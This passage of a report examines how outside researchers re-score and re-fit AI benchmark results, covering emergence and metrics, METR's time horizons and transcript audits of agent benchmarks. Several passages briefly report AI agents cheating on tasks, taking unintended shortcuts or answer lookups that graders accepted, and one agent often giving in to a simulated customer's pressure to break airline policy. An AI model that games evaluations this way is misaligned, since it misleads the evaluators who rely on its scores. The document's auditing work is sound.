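The choice of metric also affects comparisons between developers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) warns that the metric alone may determine whether models appear to be converging or drifting apart. Suppose that two models get 90% and 95% of tokens right, and that their successors get 98% and 99% right. The gap per token has shrunk from 5 points to 1, but under the p^L formula the gap in accuracy on 50-token answers has grown from 7 points to 24.

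Wei also points to jumps that remain when the metric changes. In the 2022 paper, scores on three text-generation tasks jumped under every metric that BIG-Bench offered, including BLEU and ROUGE, which give credit for overlapping words and phrases. This evidence is weaker than it looks because BLEU and ROUGE can also change sharply. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the match rates for sequences of one to four words, so it drops to zero if no four-word sequence matches. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both BLEU and a version of ROUGE fell steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%.

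A better example is transliterating the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss, a continuous metric, has a large kink. Wei also mentions tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. The p^L formula can't produce this from steady progress, since p^L rises whenever p rises. Something in the models' answers must have gotten worse before it improved.

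### Can anyone predict the jumps?

Emergence was also a claim about forecasting, and changing the metric afterwards doesn't show that anyone could have predicted a jump. Wei notes that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's losses from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, while other behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the compute. A smooth metric would help if researchers could use it to predict when the strict score would rise, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they could. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly objected in Quanta Magazine (2024) that the Stanford paper doesn't explain which metrics will show abrupt improvements, or when.

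Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, addressed the question with 56,143 published BIG-Bench records. Each record gives one model's score on one task with a given number of worked examples in the prompt. The researchers trained a small neural network on most of the records and used it to predict the rest. Its predictions explained 94% of the variance in scores on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, and 95% on the others. Modified arithmetic, which is on the emergent list, was one of the most predictable tasks.

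However, Ye and colleagues had split the records at random, so the network had often seen the same model on the same task with one more or one fewer example, and could learn about a jump from that record. When they held out whole model families and whole tasks together, the explained variance across all tasks fell from 95% to 86%. They also found larger models harder to predict than smaller ones. So once one model family has shown a jump, outsiders can make a good guess about other families, but this doesn't help them predict a jump that no model has shown yet.

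*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, which had found that the error rate averaged over many tasks follows a power law. Lourie and colleagues examined each task separately and found that only 18 of the 46 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably, meaning that the score followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential.

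Lourie and colleagues describe five irregular patterns among the other 28 tasks, and only one of them, sudden breakthroughs, fits the description of an emergent ability. On other tasks, performance fell with scale, changed direction, was very noisy or had no trend. They didn't rescore the tasks with other metrics, so some of these curves might become regular with a continuous metric or a larger test set. Still, forecasts of the published scores would have failed more often than not.

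Whether a task looks predictable can also depend on which models were tested. Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on the same text of 200 checkpoints that another team had released, then compared that team's results on ten of the tasks with Gadre's. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, changed direction in Gadre's results but improved cleanly in the other team's. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, improved in Gadre's results but showed no trend in the other team's, whose models covered too narrow a range of losses.

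### Thresholds that survive a continuous metric

Du and colleagues, at the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, trained three models of their own, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and plotted scores against training loss instead of model size. Checkpoints with the same loss had about the same scores, whichever model they came from.

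On four datasets, the models stayed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and two sets of maths word problems, one in English and one in Chinese. Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with continuous metrics for the two exam benchmarks. The probability of the correct option started to rise at about the same loss. The Brier score improved earlier, but until the loss reached the threshold it was no better than 0.75, the score a model would get by giving every option equal probability.

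This is good evidence that strict metrics don't explain every case. A threshold remains after the change of metric, but it isn't very sudden, since Du and colleagues describe performance as climbing gradually after it. Their definition of an emergent ability only requires that models with higher loss lack the ability and models with lower loss have it.

It is also unclear what the models learn at the threshold. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that MMLU scores jump when a model learns the multiple-choice format. If so, the model could know some of the answers before its score rises. But Du and colleagues found that scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. They suspect the difference is due to how hard the questions are. Their threshold of 2.2 also applies only to their mix of training text and their way of splitting it into tokens,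 so outsiders can't look for the same threshold in another developer's loss curve.

### One run for each size

Almost all of these curves use a single training run for each model size. Each run starts with random parameter values and uses the data in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so a different seed gives a different model.

Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that did well and one that failed. The share of successful runs mostly grew gradually with model size. In a similar experiment with counting, two seeds with the same data and settings gave different curves, one with a sharp jump and the other almost straight.

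Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, so the clusters didn't come from the metric. They then tested a real language model, the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, resetting its last attention layer and its output layer 80 times and retraining it each time on a mix of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mix, some runs scored near zero and others scored 25% or more. The distribution of MMLU loss across runs also had more than one peak (p < 0.001).

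The runs near zero had failed to give valid multiple-choice answers, so this split largely reflects format. Resetting two layers also differs from training a model from scratch. Zhao and colleagues did it because repeating the full training of large models many times would cost too much. That cost is also why nobody knows how much frontier models vary in this way.

Their results give each side some support. The gradual growth in successful runs suggests that a jump at one particular size can be luck. But the addition models could not learn to handle longer numbers at all with two layers, and some learned to do it very well with three. This sudden change in what a model can learn happened well before most runs succeeded.

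### What rescoring can and cannot settle

The reanalysis found that a flat accuracy curve followed by a jump doesn't show that the smaller models lacked the ability, or that anything sudden happened inside the larger ones. It didn't refute the observation that scores on useful metrics can rise sharply with little sign of this in smaller models' results, and it left open whether some abilities arise abruptly.

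Researchers still disagree about how much of the sharp rises the choice of metric explains. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) attributes them largely to nonlinear metrics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that metrics explain some cases but not all. It cites sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations. The review's position fits the evidence better, although some of those changes happened during a single training run and so don't directly show how abilities change with model size.

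The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are. It gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance jumped once people prompted models to work step by step. Rescoring old answers can't explain away a jump like this, because the new prompt changed the answers.

*From Approximation to Emergence* lists checks that a claim of emergence should survive. An outsider with published outputs can separate easy questions from hard ones, and can try a continuous metric if the developer released probabilities or full answers. Varying the prompts or removing the worked examples requires access to the model. Looking for internal changes that come before the jump requires the model's weights, and probably its checkpoints.

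Even together, these checks would miss the variation between training runs. Suppose that a run either learns a task or doesn't, and that the chance of learning it is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive model sizes. Averaged over many runs, performance rises evenly. But a developer who trains one model of each size has a 54% chance of seeing a clean jump at the second, third or fourth size, where every smaller model fails and every model from that size up succeeds. The published outputs would look the same if the task had a fixed threshold at that size, so rescoring them with another metric could not distinguish the two cases. That would require training more models of each size.

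## Refitting released per-task results: METR's time horizons

Instead of rescoring answers, outsiders can also accept the published scores and change the statistics that turn them into a headline number. Much of this work uses data from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models but doesn't develop them. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time human experts need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

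METR's graph of time horizons against release dates shows exponential growth and has been influential well beyond AI research. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit it with helping to build support for slowing AI development. Outside refits of the data often differ on a particular model's horizon, sometimes by a factor of ten, but they barely change the estimated growth rate.

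### What METR releases

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its current measurements, links to the analysis code and raw data. Each row of the data covers one attempt by one AI model at one task, and shows whether the attempt succeeded and how long the task takes people. It also labels that human time as an "estimate" or a "baseline", which means that at least one person completed the task under timed conditions.

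The individual human times are missing from METR's released data. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, February 2026) reports that the file gave only the geometric mean of the successful attempts at each task. If the file gives two hours, two people may each have taken two hours, or one may have taken one hour and the other four. An outsider can't tell which, and so can't say how uncertain the two-hour figure is.

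Most of the tasks are private too. METR has published instructions and solutions for 34 of the 228, or 15%. Keeping the rest private makes it harder for developers to train on them, but also prevents outsiders from judging whether a task is fair or an estimated time is plausible. METR's staff also review runs in which a model may have cheated and change some of the scores, so anyone who refits the results without reading transcripts has to accept METR's scoring decisions.

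### From pass or fail to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Outside researchers have mostly refitted a later version, Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people from about a second to 30 hours and fall into some 80 families of similar problems. Each AI model attempts each task about six to eight times.

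For each AI model, METR fits a logistic curve, which turns the length of a task into a probability of success:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time in minutes, and a and b are the two numbers to estimate. The left side is the log odds, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the log odds by b. The 50% horizon is therefore the time at which a = b log₂(t), or t = 2^(a/b).

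Suppose a fit gives a = 4.2 and b = 0.6 (invented values). Then a/b is 7, and the horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes.

| Human time | Log odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4.2 | 98.5% |
| 16 minutes | 1.8 | 86% |
| 128 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 512 minutes | −1.2 | 23% |

The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, which have a natural logarithm of 1.386. Since (4.2 − 1.386)/0.6 is 4.69, the horizon is 2^4.69 minutes.

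METR then plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. If one model had a horizon of 128 minutes and a model released a year later had a horizon of 1,024 minutes, the horizon would have doubled three times in 12 months, or once every four months. METR does not use release dates to fit the individual curves.

To keep a few similar tasks from dominating, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. For the same reason, it calculates confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resamples families first, then tasks within them, then attempts.

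### Other curves through the same results

The logistic curve is a convenient choice, but success may not fall with task length in exactly this way. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a post by the LessWrong user shash42, pointed out that the curve was fitted to little data in the range that mattered most. The best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks of that length.

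In the discussion that followed, a commenter described a refit that doesn't use a logistic curve. It estimates the success rate at each point on a fine grid of task lengths with a local linear regression, which relies on tasks of similar length. The model's confidence set contains every length at which the data can't rule out a 50% success rate. The intervals were somewhat wider than METR's, because a logistic curve also uses tasks far from the length where success crosses 50%. The overall trend was similar.

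Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simpler curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant risk of failure for each minute of human time could explain METR's results. The success rate then halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

p = 0.5^(t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon. This formula has one number to estimate instead of two, and it fixes all the other horizons. The 80% horizon is always 32% of h and the 99% horizon about 1.4%, so a model with a two-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of under two minutes.

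Ord later withdrew the assumption of constant risk in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he accepts Gus Hamilton's analysis that the risk of failure falls as a task continues. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, which replaces t/h in Ord's formula with (t/h)^K. If K is below 1, the AI agent does worse than Ord's formula predicts on tasks shorter than h and better on longer ones. For example, with a hypothetical K of 0.6 and an h of two hours, the success rate on eight-hour tasks would be 20% instead of 6%, and the 80% horizon would be 18 minutes instead of 39.

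In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, compared many such curves. He left out one task family at a time and tested how well each curve predicted it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model did best, but the Weibull curve, local regression and METR's own formula did similarly well, so the data give little reason to prefer one shape over another. The choice of method mattered most for Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon varied across reasonable methods by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and about 2 at 80%.

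### Tasks of equal length that differ in difficulty

METR's formula gives all tasks of the same length the same chance of success, but in practice the chance varies from task to task. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, yet on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across the data. If the logistic fit were right and repeated attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts should be all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

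Moss addressed this with item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In Moss's version, a task's difficulty depends partly on its length and partly on a random component. The random component is large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

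With so much variation, an "80% horizon" can have two meanings. Moss calls it typical if it is the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty, and marginal if it is the length at which the model succeeds on 80% of attempts across all tasks of that length. Suppose that half the tasks of some length are easier than average by 3 units of log odds and half are harder by the same amount. A model with an 80% chance on an average task then succeeds 99% of the time on the easy half but only 17% on the hard half, or 58% overall. If its chance on an average task is 50%, it succeeds 95% of the time on the easy half and 5% on the hard half, which still averages 50%, so the two definitions give different 80% horizons but the same 50% horizon.

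For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's figure of about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were too high by roughly a factor of ten.

METR researchers replied under the post that METR fits its curve to all attempts at tasks of all difficulties, so variation in difficulty already makes the curve flatter and lowers the 80% horizon. METR's result should therefore be closer to the marginal figure than to the typical one. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's typical horizon was about 110 minutes and his marginal horizon about 5, while METR's figure was 42. Moss conceded that it was wrong to describe METR's method as measuring the typical horizon, but doubted that it measured the marginal one either.

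A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian version that also used the marginal definition. Its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's. The statistician suspected that this analysis differed from Moss's because of tasks for which METR only had estimated human times. Moss included those tasks when measuring the variation in difficulty, so a task with a wrong estimate looks unusually easy or hard for AI. The statistician's analysis used only tasks that people had completed.

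Barry's local regression is a more direct test because it averages the results of easy and hard tasks of similar length without modelling difficulty. Barry reports it with an adjustment for errors in the human times. Undoing that adjustment gives an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes for Opus 4.6, against 70 minutes with METR's formula. If METR's figure were ten times too high, the local regression should have given a much lower one. Moss's low values therefore probably come from the model of difficulty rather than from the pass rates.

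Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Kwa (2026) had written in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a post on METR's blog, that a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, would be better, but that there were too few tasks to fit many more parameters. Barry tried a separate spline for each AI model, but these didn't beat the simpler curves. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a single spline to 26 AI models together, so that the results from all of them determined its shape.

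The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI, although some take people 15 times as long as others. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though METR's graph shows both as a tenfold increase. The new fits predicted held-out task families better than the simpler one on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

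They also estimated each AI model's ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). So the points on METR's graph seem to be good measures of ability even where they estimate task length poorly. This depends on human time being a good guide to difficulty, as it mostly is in METR's suite. Kwa notes that OpenAI found no correlation between price and model success on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, although a job's price should roughly reflect the hours of work.

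### A penalty in METR's own code

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had affected all its measurements. Its code had included a penalty on steep slopes, known as regularisation, which made every curve too shallow. According to Barry, the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. METR's code was on GitHub, where outsiders could have spotted the penalty, but neither Barry, in the note, nor METR, in its change log, says who found it.

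The horizon estimates for the strongest models changed most because almost all the tasks are shorter than those models' horizons. Their curves reach 50% beyond most of the data, and a shallower curve reaches it at a longer task length. If a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and its log odds of success fall by 0.5 with each doubling of task length, it reaches 50% at 6.8 hours. If they fall by 0.45 instead, it reaches 50% at 8.5 hours.

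The same problem makes METR's fit sensitive to very short tasks. A logistic curve can predict a 99.9% success rate on them, but AI models sometimes fail them for odd reasons. METR chooses the curve by maximum likelihood, which penalizes a failure ten times as heavily when the predicted success rate is 99.9% as when it is 50%. These penalties make the fitted curve shallower, which raises a strong model's 50% horizon. Barry tested this by redoing the fit as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its measured horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

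Barry also tried other changes to the analysis of Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

The drop with private tasks comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. The improvement looks like a sign of training on those tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and Barry's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry thinks the difference mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

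All the values in the table are within METR's own 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR had already warned about this much uncertainty. In January, Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5, published as 4 hours 49 minutes, was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. However, most of the changes Barry tried lower the 50% horizon, so the headline number is probably somewhat high, which the interval alone doesn't show.

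*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, another outside critique, criticizes METR's graph for cutting off the top of the interval for Opus 4.6 and points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, although Sonnet is clearly the better model. But both models attempted the same tasks, so an unusually easy selection would raise both horizons, and the ranking is more certain than the two intervals suggest. Kwa says the error bars for such comparisons are a bit smaller, but still too large for a 10% lead to mean anything.

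### How long do the tasks take people?

METR measures everything else against the human times. In *Against the METR graph* (2026), published by the AI news site Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark isn't good enough for the role it has acquired. Witkin particularly criticises the human baselines, because METR had to guess many of the times and the errors may be correlated. Independent errors mostly cancel out over many tasks, but if METR's staff tend to overestimate long tasks, adding more long tasks won't correct the bias.

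Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measured human completion time for 29% of the 228 tasks and used expert estimates instead. The problem is worse among the longest tasks, which matter most for current models. A statistician who works with METR commented on Moss's post that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured times, and was surprised that critics didn't discuss this more.

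Barry used tasks with more than one recorded time to estimate the size of the errors. About 80% of individual human attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of METR's estimates were within a factor of four. Even if these errors are random, they don't fully cancel at the top of the range, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR overestimated. This makes the strongest models look better than they are.

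To estimate the effect, Barry added more random error to the human times, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This suggests that correcting for the errors would lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40% under METR's formula. The estimate is highly uncertain, since doubling the existing error in the simulations sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

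METR ignores people's failed attempts at tasks, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But someone who gives up after six hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that taking failures into account raises horizons by 28–47%. This increase is about as large as the reduction from Barry's adjustment, so METR's published horizons could be too high or too low, depending on which effect is stronger.

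ErnestScribbler also included the uncertainty in the human times when estimating the horizons, which widened the horizons' intervals by 14%. That calculation treats the errors as random. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower all the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares AI models with people's success rate at each task length, because people are also less reliable on long tasks. METR instead requires the same 50% success rate at every length. The absurd figure in the title, more than 800,000 years, shows how far a horizon can move when its definition changes. The author admits that the result is very sensitive to METR's human data and argues that METR's fixed success rate probably understates progress.

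A commenter on Witkin's article in Transformer objected to its claim that the graph "cannot be saved". The commenter thought the graph clearly contained some information, and that critics should predict where its results will and won't generalise. The refits partly help with this by showing which of METR's results depend on the exact human times.

### The growth rate

Growth in time horizons is much less sensitive to these choices, because METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, correcting the error lowers the whole line without changing its slope. With a doubling time of four months, models would reach any given horizon four months later than METR's line predicts.

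The refits support METR's finding of exponential growth. Moss found a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, compared with METR's estimate of about four. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, no variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The forum commenter who used local regression reported that even changing horizons by 75–150% had no effect on the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian say they don't dispute the exponential growth. All of them used METR's tasks and scores, so they confirm the calculation but can't show that other tasks would give the same trend. METR has tested this with new data and found similar exponential growth in other fields. Horizons in those fields can be very different, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen.

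The choice of period affects the estimated growth rate far more than the choice of curve. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of faster growth since 2024. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026), a forum post on the Time Horizon 1.1 update, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Over three years, tenfold annual growth multiplies horizons by 1,000, while threefold growth multiplies them by 27.

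An error in the human times can also change the growth rate if it gets larger as tasks get longer. Kwa argues that this hardly affects the long-run trend, because the tasks cover a range of about 10,000 to one, or 13 doublings. If METR's longest tasks take half as long as it thinks, the range is still 12 doublings. But the effect on a single year can be large. If horizons appear to double three times in a year, but one of those doublings comes from overestimating how long the long tasks take, the true doubling time is six months instead of four. Kwa credits a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that such errors could make METR misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

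ErnestScribbler also suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to the others, and time horizons are growing faster than they appear to be. METR's published data can't rule this out, so ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test it.

Forecasts also depend on whether growth stays exponential. Moss fitted four growth curves to ability, which is roughly the logarithm of the horizon. The linear curve means horizons grow exponentially, the quadratic means their growth rate rises over time, the power law can bend either way, and the last curve levels off. The four curves fit the data about equally well but give very different dates for reaching a 50% horizon of a month or of 125 years. Moss chose 125 years because the AI Futures Project uses it in its forecasts of automated coding.

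| Curve for ability | One month, mean date | 125 years, mean date | 125 years, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |

The curve that levels off almost never reaches either threshold. By comparison, the disputed definition of the 80% horizon has a modest effect on the dates. Switching from Moss's typical definition to the marginal one delays the one-month threshold by 20 months under the linear curve and 11 months under the quadratic one.

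A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that the other curves probably wouldn't fit the early models well. Moss refitted all four curves to the longer record and still found little difference in fit. METR's web page says that an exponential fits the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend. This doesn't contradict Moss, who didn't test a linear trend in METR's sense, where the horizon grows by a fixed amount each year. Kwa agrees that the future shape is uncertain and expects growth to become faster than exponential eventually. Kwa writes that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing the assumed rate of acceleration can move the arrival of automated coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

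By early 2026, the best models were becoming too capable for the test to measure well. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, according to Cotra, who works at METR. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published updated time horizons on 20 November 2026, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons double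 roughly every 3.6 months.

That doubling time is just below Moss's interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months, which Moss had described as too narrow. The difference could be due to faster progress or to the changes METR made to the tasks at the same time. Comparing the same AI models' scores on the old and new tasks would help to separate the two explanations.

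## Reading released transcripts, code patches and vote records

An outsider who wants to check the recorded passes and failures that METR's refitters had to accept needs the transcripts of the runs or the code the models submitted. These records show that a pass can be a real solution, a shortcut the test's designers didn't intend, or a wrong answer the grader accepted. A failure can be a correct answer the grader rejected, or a run in which the browser crashed.

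Some errors made models look worse than they were, and Kirgis and colleagues list several. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of METR tasks, lowered the measured performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, allowed too little tolerance in numerical answers and underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. Other errors made models look better. The answer lookups reported in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, from a Princeton project known as HAL, included eight cases on a web research test. HAL's researchers also found that one agent program for a customer-service test included real test questions among its worked examples, and they had to discard runs they had already paid for.

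### From transcripts to a corrected score

An analyst usually can't read everything, so they start with a sample. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests combining random sampling with a search for suspicious runs, such as successes that took very few steps, runs that hit a length limit, and runs by agents that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones. Reading suspicious runs is a good way to find problems, but estimating how common those problems are requires a random sample.

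The analyst then writes a rubric, a set of rules for sorting runs into categories. Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a broad question, such as why the agent failed, and reading transcripts until the analyst can replace that question with specific conditions. In their rubric for failures caused by the benchmark, the labeller must first check that the agent followed the written policy and the user's instructions.

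People or language models can apply the rubric. The HAL team used Docent, a tool that searches transcripts for a described behaviour with a language model, on 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Agents may also meet obstacles in runs that succeed, so this doesn't mean that obstacles caused 40% of the failures. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise comparing how often a behaviour occurs in successes and in failures, and avoiding causal claims without an experiment.

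Labels also need checking against a second labeller. Raw agreement can mislead, since two people who each flag half the tasks at random will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected measure of agreement is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The analyst then recomputes the published score by regrading runs or leaving out faulty tasks.

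### An airline test with 25 faulty tasks

Kirgis and colleagues applied this method to τ-Bench Airline, in which an airline customer service agent talks to a customer played by another language model, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a written policy. The researchers used runs of 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They measured pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every attempt would score 33%.

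To develop the rubric, the researchers looked for tasks that almost no agent solved and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then applied it to failed runs, with access to the transcript, the policy and the reference solution. The researchers checked each task by hand and judged 25 of the 50 to be faulty. Nine had a reference solution that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

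They later learned that a team at Amazon had reviewed the same tasks, which allowed a comparison. The kappa values below can be calculated from the published counts.

| Labeller | Tasks flagged | Also flagged by Kirgis and colleagues | Agreement on all 50 tasks | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 20 | 82% | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 80% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 72% | 0.44 |

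The models flagged nearly all the tasks that the researchers considered faulty, but also many that the researchers considered sound. They are useful for making a shortlist, but deleting everything GPT-5 flagged would have removed 12 sound tasks. Even the two human teams disagreed about nine tasks, so the figure of 25 is partly a matter of judgement.

Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages are equivalent to 10.4 of 50 tasks and 10 of 25, so the faulty tasks had contributed almost nothing to the original score. Broken tasks would have this effect, but removing the 25 hardest tasks from any benchmark would also raise the average, so the case for the correction rests on the review of each task rather than the size of the increase. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark had hidden about half of the agents' capability, which assumes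 that agents would do as well on repaired versions of the faulty tasks as on the others. The rubric also covered only failed runs, so it could not identify incorrect work that had been marked correct.

The transcripts also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

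### When the log itself is wrong

HAL had also published results on τ-Bench Airline for agents built with different scaffolds (the prompts, tools and control code around a model). Across nine models and the 41 tasks that require using the database, its general-purpose scaffold, Generalist, scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for this benchmark. A reader could have concluded that general-purpose agents are much less accurate.

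Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to the grader. The benchmark grades a conversation only when it formally ends. Generalist often sent a closing message and stopped, which didn't count as an ending, and HAL stored the ungraded conversation as a failure. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of Generalist's. Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions in the benchmark's software and scored them by the benchmark's own rule, without running any agent or model. This raised Generalist's accuracy from 30% to 43% and closed the gap.

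But this doesn't show that the two scaffolds are equally good at customer service. Most of Generalist's gain came from tasks in which the correct solution leaves the database unchanged, and on those tasks the benchmark passes any agent that changes nothing. On tasks that require a change, its accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%. The new passes on these tasks are clearer successes, because the agent made the required change in all 23 conversations. Liu also accepted the benchmark's reference solutions, including those that Kirgis and colleagues consider faulty.

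A less obvious error in the logs mixed the grader's actions with the agent's. To find the correct final state of the database, the grader runs the reference solution through the same software that the agent used, and the software adds those steps to the agent's list of actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, but the list showed the complete correct sequence. Liu separated the agent's actions from the grader's by matching the list against the tool calls in the model's raw output. The first version of this analysis missed 73 conversations in which the grader's actions were in the middle of the list, and Liu published a correction. HAL's maintainers reproduced the grading and logging errors, along with a third error that had doubled the reported cost of many runs.

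### SWE-bench Verified

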